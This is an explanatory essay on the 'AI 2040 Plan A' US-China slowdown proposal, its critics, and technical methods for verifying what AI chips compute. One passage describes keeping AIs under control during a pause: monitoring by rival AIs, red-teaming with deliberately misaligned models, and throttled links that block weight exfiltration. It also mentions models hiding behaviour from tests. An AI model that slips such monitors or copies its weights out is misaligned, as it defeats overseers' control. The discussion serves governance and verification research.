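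A complete halt to training is simpler to check than a limit on new models' capabilities, and companies can keep serving customers with their existing models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, inspectors would probably confirm only that the chips were running finished models. Larsen lists the ability to convert existing data centres for this purpose among the work started but not finished.

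#### How much compute the deal would cover

Accounts of the plan give two figures for how much compute governments could track. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Alexander writes that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips even if a government had tried to hide some.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that 1.5 million H100e would be hidden in a world with 200 million, leaving 99.25 per cent visible. Alexander's figure is close to the project's worst case.

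These are all shares of the world's compute. Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips, which is a much stronger claim. In the scenario, China has about 8 per cent of the world's compute before the deal, or 16 million H100e. If it hid 1.5 per cent of those, the hidden 240,000 would need more than three years for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. The median estimate of 1.5 million is about 9 per cent of China's chips and would complete the same run in 190 days. Applying the world percentage to China alone therefore makes the inspections look several times better than the project expects.

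#### Public research and closed weights

When training resumes, companies work under a rule that the project calls Total Research Transparency. *AI 2040 transparency plan* requires them to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation, but lets them keep the model weights and much of the training data secret. They also have to give the public continuing access to their best models, because outsiders learn much more from using a model than from reading test results and summaries. The supplement offers four versions of transparency, three of which are compatible with Plan A. The fourth works only if frontier development has stopped.

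Publication lets each government see what the other's companies are trying, and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea, arguing that people could then learn which developments are frightening and stop them. It treats audits by independent experts as a weaker substitute.

The project keeps weights closed for two reasons. First, a hidden project with a sufficiently capable model could use it to start an intelligence explosion. Second, developers can train a closed model to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but anyone who has the weights can easily remove that training.

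#### The ceiling and the long hold

From the early 2030s, the two countries raise the capability ceiling together. A joint body called the Consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and most improvement comes from larger training runs. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop at AI that matches the best human experts. Without restrictions, superintelligence would follow only two months later in the scenario. Plan A stretches that gap to about five years.

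A reader of Zvi's post doubts that anyone could do this. He expects millions of expert-level AIs, working for years, to produce superintelligence long before 2040. The Consortium can ban a training run, but it can't stop every AI from having useful ideas. The plan depends on developers being unable to apply those ideas without a large run that inspectors would notice.

During the hold, the AIs don't have to be fully trustworthy, because guards and monitoring keep them inside their data centres. AIs from other companies and countries watch their actions and report anything suspicious to people. Testers repeatedly attack the security, sometimes using AIs they have deliberately misaligned. Connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. For a 10-terabyte model to take 30 years to copy, the connection would have to run at about 85 kilobits per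 second, little faster than an old dial-up modem. A site with that connection could not serve many customers, so the plan needs much larger models or a reliable way of checking outgoing data.

The AIs spend this period on alignment research. Alexander describes it as about ten years' work, although the scenario's dates allow only about five. The AIs also take over most white-collar jobs. The American government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 per cent a year on average.

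Growth this fast could start another race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them monitor. Zvi considers the growth forecast optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. The inspections would, but it is less clear that the public would still support the deal, because slower growth would shrink the dividend that gives them a reason to.

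### Mutually assured compute destruction

Inspections can reveal a violation but can't stop one, so Plan A arranges for a government that breaks the deal to lose its data centres. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, except that Plan A's members deliberately build their data centres within the rival's reach.

In Plan A, China puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. Both hosts receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. According to the scenario, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, if the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed.

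In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes a second mechanism, in which each country's chips work only while the other country keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. Each side can therefore switch off the other's chips remotely, and it can also attack the buildings that house them. Both keep some older chips in storage, in the proportions they held before the deal.

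Suppose a government values staying in the agreement at 1, a successful secret dash to superintelligence at 3, and the loss of its data centres at 0. If the rival destroys them in time with probability *p*, cheating has an expected value of 3(1 − *p*), which is better than staying in if *p* is below two thirds. To destroy them in time, the rival must detect the violation quickly, be able to destroy the chips, and choose to do it. If the chance of success at each step is 90 per cent, *p* is 0.73 and the government does better by staying in, but at 80 per cent *p* falls to 0.51 and it does better by cheating.

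Davidson doubts all three steps. The cheating country could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so he wants developers to train AIs everywhere to refuse such work. It could also secretly disable the remote switch and fly in troops to defend the buildings, so he would ban each country's forces from the area around its own sites. A third power would make this harder, because if Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the second group.

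He worries most about whether the honest side would choose to enforce the deal. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the honest side from enforcing the deal, because destroying the cheat's data centres means losing its own. Enforcement would also weaken China relative to the United States. By 2040 China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 per cent, but China has only 8 per cent of the stored chips and the United States has 80 per cent. China would therefore go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Enforcement would also have to cover chip factories and robots, which the cheat could otherwise use to rebuild, and by then these make up most of the physical economy.

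Davidson suggests preventing hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies. It would also give AI control of weapons years before that would be safe, according to the plan.

The choice of host countries has also drawn criticism. Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target. Zvi thinks winning their acceptance would not be especially hard if the money were good enough.

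#### Why the amount of compute makes failure worse

Davidson's "dry tinder", the stock of chips that a collapsed deal would release, grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. The two 100-fold increases equal four tenfold ones, which would make the explosion about 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about 14 hours.

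The estimate of five times agrees with the most pessimistic answer in the earlier poll of safety researchers, who estimated how fast they could work with a tenth of their compute. The other answers imply much slower intelligence explosions but more dangerous hidden projects, as the last column shows for a project with 500,000 H100e.

| Effect of ten times the compute on research speed | A one-year explosion, if it began in 2040 | Time for the hidden project to match one year of open research |
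|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 hours | 41 years |
| 2.5 times | 9 days | 8 years |
| 1.7 times | 7 weeks | 3 years |

The figures extrapolate far beyond the questions in a small poll, but the pattern holds however much research depends on compute. If it depends heavily on compute, hidden projects are hopeless and a collapse of the deal is extremely dangerous. If it depends on compute less, a collapse leaves more time to respond, but hidden projects become a serious threat. Plan A's supporters can't assume heavy dependence when they discuss cheating and weaker dependence when they discuss collapse.

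According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the team expects a world war after a failed Plan A to be no worse than any other war fought with advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with the team's estimate of how compute speeds up research. Davidson thinks the added risk depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If extinction is 99 per cent likely anyway, a faster intelligence explosion adds little risk. If the risk is only 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, Plan A's chips could create a new danger.

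### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other courses that the United States could take.

| Plan | What the United States does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a supervised slowdown with China | Inspections and a believable threat of destruction |
| B | Sabotages China's projects to gain time | Attacks that work without starting a war |
| C | Slows down alone, using up its lead | A long lead and a leader willing to spend it |
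| D | Races to superintelligence | Solving alignment along the way |
| S | Shuts down frontier development | A ban that lasts until people know how to proceed |

The project expects Plan D to end with humans losing control. It also doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead or would slow down alone, which counts against Plan C. The typical answer in the informal poll mentioned earlier was that a leader would give up one month of a three-month lead for safety, whereas Plan A allows about 11 years.

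The project also objects that even if a company in the race aligned its AI, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The same objection applies to Plan B, since successful sabotage would leave one side far ahead.

The project is more sympathetic to Plan S, but thinks that a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and return the world to a dangerous race. If a deal has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57 per cent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 2 per cent, those figures rise to 80 per cent and 55 per cent.

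This favours Plan A only if its members finish the alignment work by 2040. If the work takes 30 years either way, they will have spent most of that time with much more dangerous AI in their data centres. The project accepts this and recommends Plan S to anyone who thinks a deal would be stable and that more capable AI would not help much with safety.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does think so. He calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people who use AI to help with alignment research to settle on wrong answers. He thinks Plan A is most useful for the evidence it might produce, which could persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. The two plans are also somewhat similar, since the project thinks the best version of Plan S would stop development for several years and then resume it carefully.

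One obvious option, a US government takeover of the AI companies, is missing. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why an alarmed government wouldn't do this, since it has legal powers to direct private industry and voters would easily understand the idea. The reader doubts that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership. A takeover would make it easier for the US government to keep its promises, but it would give fewer people control of superintelligence, which the project wants to avoid.

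### Other designs

#### Limit chips and let software improve

Plan A slows algorithms and lets compute grow. Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories, and raise capability slowly through better software. This would stop the build-up of compute that could fuel a sudden jump in capability.

The main argument for Plan A's order is safety. Developers with plenty of compute can build very large models that reason in readable text, while those with less would have a stronger incentive to use "neuralese", internal reasoning that people can't read. Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson proposes reducing leaks through better security and algorithms that run well only on large clusters or particular chips.

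He isn't sure which order is safer, so he favours limiting chips first because that is easier to reverse. Governments could build more chips later if they needed them, whereas governments that had built first would have to destroy hugely valuable data centres and factories to change course. The argument is good, provided that software progress can be kept slow while chips are scarce. If it can't, the first few years might use up the time that the deal was meant to provide.

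Larsen's case for building more data centres depends on demanding conditions, all of which must hold. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, fast growth must bring large benefits, for example because covert projects are a serious concern, and both inspections and the threat of destruction must be reliable.

#### Dismantle the chip industry

A longer shutdown could include dismantling the chips as well as stopping training runs. A violator would then have to rebuild the industry first, so a collapse of the deal would be far less sudden. Kokotajlo considers this variant plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but he sees a problem with hidden chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 would be insignificant beside Plan A's legal stock, but it might be one of the most powerful in a world that had scrapped the rest. Dismantling therefore suits people who worry more about the deal collapsing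 than about cheating.

#### Prepare to slow down later

The Institute for Progress proposes something much smaller. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would prepare governments for "pacing", a slowdown they would begin only if conditions called for it. Each measure has to be cheap or clearly beneficial even if AI never automates AI research. The measures also shouldn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that a few companies could capture.

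The recommendations cover seven areas. Some would show the government and the public more of what AI companies are automating, and others would improve the government's ability to respond. The institute also wants faster work on technologies that make society more resilient and on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements.

This suits someone who doesn't know whether superintelligence is near. It doesn't delay anything by itself, and it leaves open who would decide to slow down and on what evidence. Plan A also needs verification technology to be ready in advance, so its supporters have good reason to back that part of the programme now.

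### Objections to the design

#### Public research could spread dangerous methods

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that publishing all research is close to the opposite of protecting it from hackers. Governments can tighten most rules later, but they can't withdraw an algorithm once everyone has read it. The reader therefore prefers plans that people can amend.

Davidson adds that the ban on dangerous algorithms creates a stock of unused methods. Companies have to publish these methods even if the Consortium forbids their use, so a country that left the deal could apply them all at once. Publishing also helps China catch up, and he worries that China could then win a race if the deal collapsed.

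The project replies in part by keeping weights secret and relying on hidden projects having little compute. It also considers algorithms very hard to contain anyway. This defence is reasonable for the early years but weakens as algorithms improve, because a published method that needs fewer chips helps a small hidden project more than a large supervised one. Auditing companies privately would avoid some of this risk, but outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

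#### Control of chips could become control of people

Ramez Naam, whom Zvi quotes, accepts that Plan A is meant to avoid authoritarianism, but he calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and thinks they violate at least the spirit of the American constitutional protections for speech and against searches. He would rather have independent audits and a society in which private actors and governments limit one another's power.

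Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules apply to expensive AI chips, not people's phones and laptops. He compares the chip rules to those requiring manufacturers and pharmacies to account for controlled medicines, which few people regard as tyranny.

The comparison fits a register of chips well. Other parts of Plan A go further. Inspectors also monitor what the chips compute, the Consortium can forbid an algorithm, and much of advanced industry has to stay in monitored zones. If home computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, the distinction between AI chips and consumer devices would also disappear. Alexander's answer is to finish before that happens.

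Under Plan A, any of two to five powers could shut down everyone's compute, including its own. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this concentrates power less than an arrangement in which one power can cut off its enemies and exempt itself. But any of the powers in Plan A could also threaten the whole economy to get something else it wanted.

#### Delay has costs

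Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, asks what anyone could have learned about the safety of Claude Mythos if the world had paused AI in 2023. He argues that safety has improved alongside capability, and that companies will keep working on it because customers want reliable products. Larsen answers that the plan's members would move quickly to expert-level AI and pause only then. They would not be waiting for ideas, because they would have better systems to study and to help with safety work.

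Alexander also considers the dangers that advanced AI might reduce, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, because every year of delay leaves people exposed to them. He concludes that a delay of decades might be worthwhile but one of centuries would not.

How serious these drawbacks are depends largely on whether superintelligence is close. A participant in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a Google DeepMind policy specialist, calls this the central disagreement and says that almost everything else follows from it. Zvi agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is close, and neither do many governments.

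#### Officials could explain away the evidence

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan but argues that its weakest part is how people behave. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* describes an appendix to the scenario in which the warning signs appear and those in charge still find reasons to dismiss them. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls for a standard of conduct for the decision-makers as well as inspections of the machines.

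The AI Futures Project knows about this danger. Its greatest worry is that a harmful AI could get through every safeguard, and its scenario includes a branch in which officials approve a faulty argument for an AI's safety. Soares expects something similar, because people who have invested in a project will want to continue it. The committee in *AI 2027* faced the same problem with Agent-4.

Buterin suggests agreeing on triggers in advance, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an extremely severe pandemic. People who doubt the danger and people who fear it could both accept these triggers, because only the second group expects them to occur. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since companies and governments have already crossed many supposed red lines.

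Plan A's ceiling has a safer default because it stays fixed until both countries raise it. If American officials explain away a warning, Chinese officials can still use the published research to check the evidence and refuse to continue. The ceiling offers no protection if both governments are impatient to raise it, and by the late 2030s both economies would depend on the next model.

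## Checking what AI chips are being used for

Plan A lets data centres keep running while it forbids some of the work they could do. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are, which gives them four jobs:

- Find data centres that nobody has declared.
- Count the chips at declared sites and confirm that they stay there.
- Check what the declared chips compute (workload verification).
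- Check that a model has the properties the agreement requires, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.

Even a complete count of AI chips doesn't show whether they are training a model or serving customers, so counting chips can't replace checking how they are used.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which it calls layers. Three rely on technology and three on people. The table matches the layers to the four jobs, although the paper divides the task a little differently and doesn't treat counting and locating chips as a separate job.

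| Layer | How it works | Jobs it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip logs its own activity | Workloads, model properties | Both sides must trust the chip's makers |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Workloads, model properties | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether declared work accounts for the power used | Workloads | Technical problems remain unsolved |
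| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | All four | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | All four | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | All four | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them, so the search for hidden data centres depends mainly on people. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a useful supplement to the layers. They think governments could start the three personnel-based layers with little preparation. But they think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal.

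Several layers of verification are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, a violator would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the people who know about a project. If a government has picked ten loyal engineers for the project, those two layers may fail together, and the chance of escape rises towards one in four.

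Baker and colleagues also limit their study to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The treaty drafted at MIRI would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, including many far below that scale.

### From logs on the chip to taps on the cable

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early plan for workload verification. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Nobody can work out the data from its hash or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including its data, code and intermediate weights. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips, ask the developer which run each belonged to, and repeat a short stretch of that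 run to check whether it produces the recorded weights.

Shavit's plan relies on the chip to report on itself. Google, Microsoft and Tencent already offer some of the technology for this. They rent out machines with "confidential computing", which keeps a customer's program and data secret even from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers this closer to production than hardware that needs a new chip design. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current AI chips provide few measurements that an outsider can trust, and explores whether the timing of test calculations could provide more.

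Confidential computing may be enough for a company to reassure a customer. It is much less convincing between rival states, because each would suspect the other of tampering with the chips or pressuring their manufacturer. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip in a way that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. After three decades of trying, arms control researchers have produced only extremely simple electronic devices that both sides trust.

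### The low-trust design

In June 2026 MIRI published Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft of a design that collects its evidence outside the chips. Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes in it. The design has two parties, an operator who owns the chips and an inspector from the rival country. As a worst case, Cankaya treats each as a government that colludes with its own companies and has the best cyberattack skills in the world.

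A customer's question to an AI model would pass through the system like this:

1. The operator keeps a manifest, which states what its chips were doing and which recorded data belong to each task.
2. The question enters the data centre and the answer leaves through a cable with a network tap on it. The tap copies the traffic but doesn't interpret it.
3. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data and sends only the hashes out. The operator keeps the data themselves on site, and can't change them later without breaking the match.
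4. Later, perhaps months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a small isolated cluster inside the data centre. If the data are missing or don't match, the operator has failed the check.
5. The isolated cluster runs the declared model on the same question and compares its answer with the recorded one.
6. Software checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether it was training or inference and whether the model was on the approved list.
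7. Only a result in a format agreed beforehand leaves the cluster. If all is well, this may be no more than a list of the hashes checked.

Because the inspector chooses at random what to check, a few thousand checks can cover a very large site. The inspector can also recheck old records with newer software, so a violator would have to anticipate checks that didn't exist at the time.

The design records enough to identify every calculation by a model. Cankaya thinks totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of chips doing inference, would not be enough to tell whether a country was following more specific rules. Recording this much detail makes the system adaptable, but it also means storing a lot of sensitive data, and he asks readers whether he is attempting too much.

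*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system with a narrower aim. The inspector checks how well a permitted calculation predicts each part of the output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry results from undeclared work. The paper offers three ways to repeat the calculation privately. The operator can run it in an enclosure the inspector controls, the inspector can run it in an enclosure the operator controls, or they can use a cryptographic proof.

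### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The taps that the inspector relies on are a problem for the operator, because a rival's device now reads everything that enters and leaves. Cankaya proposes letting the operator watch what the tap sends. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the same light to both sides. The operator computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent those hashes and nothing else.

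The tap might still hide information in the timing or colour of its light, so the operator converts the signal to electricity and back to light before it leaves the site. The operator could alter the message during this conversion, so a second splitter returns the converted signal to the inspector's tap, which compares it with what it sent. Both sides need to trust only the glass and other simple optical parts, which have no software and can be examined by either side under a microscope or taken to a laboratory.

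The isolated cluster uses the same principle. It contains at least three computers built from different components, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and nothing leaves the cluster unless their results agree. To falsify a result, an attacker would have to make every computer give the same wrong answer.

Repeating a large model's work requires powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for either government to verify. Each side can therefore pair a fast, untrusted machine with a very simple, trusted one. The simple machine sends the fast one the input but not the recorded output. Because the fast machine can't copy the output, it has to do the calculation, and the simple machine then compares the result with the recorded output.

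The system doesn't have to catch every violation. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the result that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If a government would lose 50 from being exposed and gain 10 from a successful violation, a detection chance just above 20 per cent is enough. But if the government expects superintelligence to bring it a permanent advantage and values success at 40, the chance must be above 80 per cent.

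False alarms are harder to deal with. A failed check might mean a violation, a software bug or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day. If checks on permitted workloads failed one time in a million, inspectors would have several unexplained failures every day. Treating every failure as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but excusing them all would give a real violator a ready explanation. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate failures, and Cankaya leaves that procedure open.

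### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation works only if repeating an honestly reported computation gives the same result. AI chips round their numbers, and the order of additions changes what gets rounded away. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large model performs enormous numbers of additions, and these small differences can eventually change a word in its answer.

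One response is to reproduce the original order. Cankaya argues that this requires five pieces of information: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single whole number. He has demonstrated exact replay with Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The AI systems that do research in Dean's forecast have trillions of weights, and Cankaya hasn't yet optimised his program for speed.

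A method called DiFR accepts small differences instead and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the recorded answer. Checking an answer this way is quicker than generating it, because DiFR processes the whole answer at once rather than piece by piece. However, some variation remains unexplained.

### What works and what is still a plan

Most of the parts exist in some form, but nobody has tested the full design against a serious attacker. The table shows how Cankaya describes the state of the parts in mid-2026.

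| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | In commercial use; Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 such devices |
| Fast hashing in simple circuits | Mostly solved in research, with no product he knows of |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | Prototype on a programmable switch, but not yet in fixed circuits |
| Exact replay | Demonstrated on a small model |
| Isolated cluster for rival states | Design, with simpler precedents in nuclear inspection |
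| Cheap shielding for whole data centres | Not available; the best power filters are mostly assembled by hand |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes a test site with racks of H100 servers, run by the start-up Lucid Computing. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo reports no measurements from either project, so they are evidence that engineers have begun, but not yet that the system works.

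#### Measuring the current

The clearest test results come from a much simpler device, a coil that measures from outside the electric current an AI chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used one to record 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on permitted work, meaning inference and idling, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

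One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. If the measured rate held, separate detectors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, since a large training run uses many at once, but a test this small can't show how well that would work. The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording makes the detector raise alarms constantly, which inspectors would notice. But if the recording is corrupt, the detector can miss training without any sign of a fault.

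#### Proving the answer by cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. If such proofs took little enough computation, an inspector could check them anywhere and the isolated cluster would be unnecessary. Cankaya treats these proofs as a second choice until the technology matures.

Provable inference is maturing quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 2.5 tokens a second. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its academic and industry partners reached about 110 tokens a second on one H100. They used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token. Anthropic said such proofs could help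 check compliance with limits on the pace of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026).

Proving every answer would take about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary inference, and up to 94 times under heavy load. Inspectors could instead check a random sample. A sample of 3,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that affects one record in a thousand. One H100 could produce the proofs for that sample in under eight hours, and the inspector's computer could check them in about 14 hours.

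But FlashProve shows only that a particular model gave a particular answer. The inspector would still need taps, sensors or some other way to check whether the chips did anything else that day.

#### How good would the checks have to be?

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds and argues that checks on inference would substantially slow forbidden training only if they met at least one:

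- Account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation.
- Wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Reduce the room for hidden information in the output to less than 0.01 per cent.

Its author knew of no prototype that reached any of them. The second looks especially difficult. To wipe memory in a way an inspector can confirm, the operator fills it with random data and then answers questions about that data. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks, so an operator could not use this method every few minutes.

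The third threshold is more promising. If a site sends out 100 megabytes of text a second, 0.01 per cent of that is 10 kilobytes a second, about the speed of Plan A's slow connections. At that rate, sending out a large model would take decades, but smaller secrets, such as an improved algorithm, would take much less time.

### How Plan A would check its chips

Plan A combines similar checks with much more regulation. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to show that they could withstand cyberattacks. Sites that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that these sites were running the code they claimed.

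Plan A makes companies publish their algorithms, so its inspectors have fewer secrets to protect. An inspector who learned how a company trained its model would gain little, and the main concerns would be the weights and customers' private data. Cankaya, by contrast, assumes that an operator also wants to hide its code and training data.

The two designs differ most over the chips themselves. Plan A includes the remote switch that lets each country halt the other's chips. Cankaya's taps only collect evidence, so a false alarm starts an investigation rather than shutting down a data centre. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools that both check and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. Plan A would let either country act alone, since a violator would never approve its own punishment. That makes the threat stronger, but also makes an error by one government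 more dangerous and brings back the need to trust complicated chips.

The order of events in Plan A suits the technology quite well, because it begins with inference alone, the easiest work for Cankaya's design to check. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so inspectors can put one boundary around them and tap the cables that cross it. A training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on internal links that carry far more data. Verified inference could therefore come first, and training could resume once inspectors could check it.

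Dean and Larsen (2026), two members of the AI 2040 team, have also proposed a measure that companies could start sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they want each company to log all its computing by purpose, user, model and data, and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute used for making AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to customers. They don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

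Whether 6 per cent is acceptable depends on the size of the company. If a company with 10 million H100e could misreport 6 per cent of them, those 600,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 16 months. The same percentage at a company with 100,000 H100e would be nearly harmless.

### Checking the model itself

The same records help with the fourth job. If a laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities and records a hash of its weights, inspectors can later confirm that customers are using the model that passed. Inspectors can also run new tests inside the isolated cluster, so the weights never leave the site.

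Checking compliance with some rules, such as a ban on using AI for covert propaganda, takes judgement. People can't read millions of records, so Cankaya suggests AI inspectors that return a short verdict. Researchers have built one that uses measurements such as power and temperature to tell training from inference and estimate a model's size. It is unclear whether such inspectors would still work if someone tried to mislead them.

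A model can pass a test and still be dangerous. Cankaya lists detecting deliberately hidden behaviour as an open problem. Baker and colleagues add that a technical rule may not achieve its purpose even if compliance can be checked reliably. The treaty in *AI 2027*'s race ending fails in this way.

### Locating chips by signal delay

Workload checks are useless if the chips have been moved out of the building. An inspector can test a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), which is enough to reach a chip 100 kilometres away and return. A chip that replies in *t* milliseconds can therefore be no more than 100 × *t* kilometres away.

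Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives its reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 400 kilometres, so it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. It can't be in China, whose nearest province is about 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take roughly 20 milliseconds. Congestion and indirect cables add delay, so they can make a chip seem further away but never nearer. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, usually enough to identify a region and sometimes a country, but not a building. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

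In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably wouldn't. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within about six months of becoming law. It had not become law by the end of 2025.

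Such a check would have to work differently under a treaty than under an export control. The United States can rely on an American company to report on chips sold abroad, but China has no reason to accept that company's word about American chips, and it distrusts the technology. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that Nvidia was rebuked in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips and disabling them remotely. Under a treaty, each side would need its own timing servers, and both would have to trust the chip's key. A chip that doesn't respond could be broken, switched off or in another country, so inspectors would still have to visit and count the chips.

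### Inspectors, seals and power meters

Governments that wanted to stop training immediately would have to use simpler methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a writer who says he isn't an expert, concludes that a pause now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new verification technology would let the data centres switch back on.

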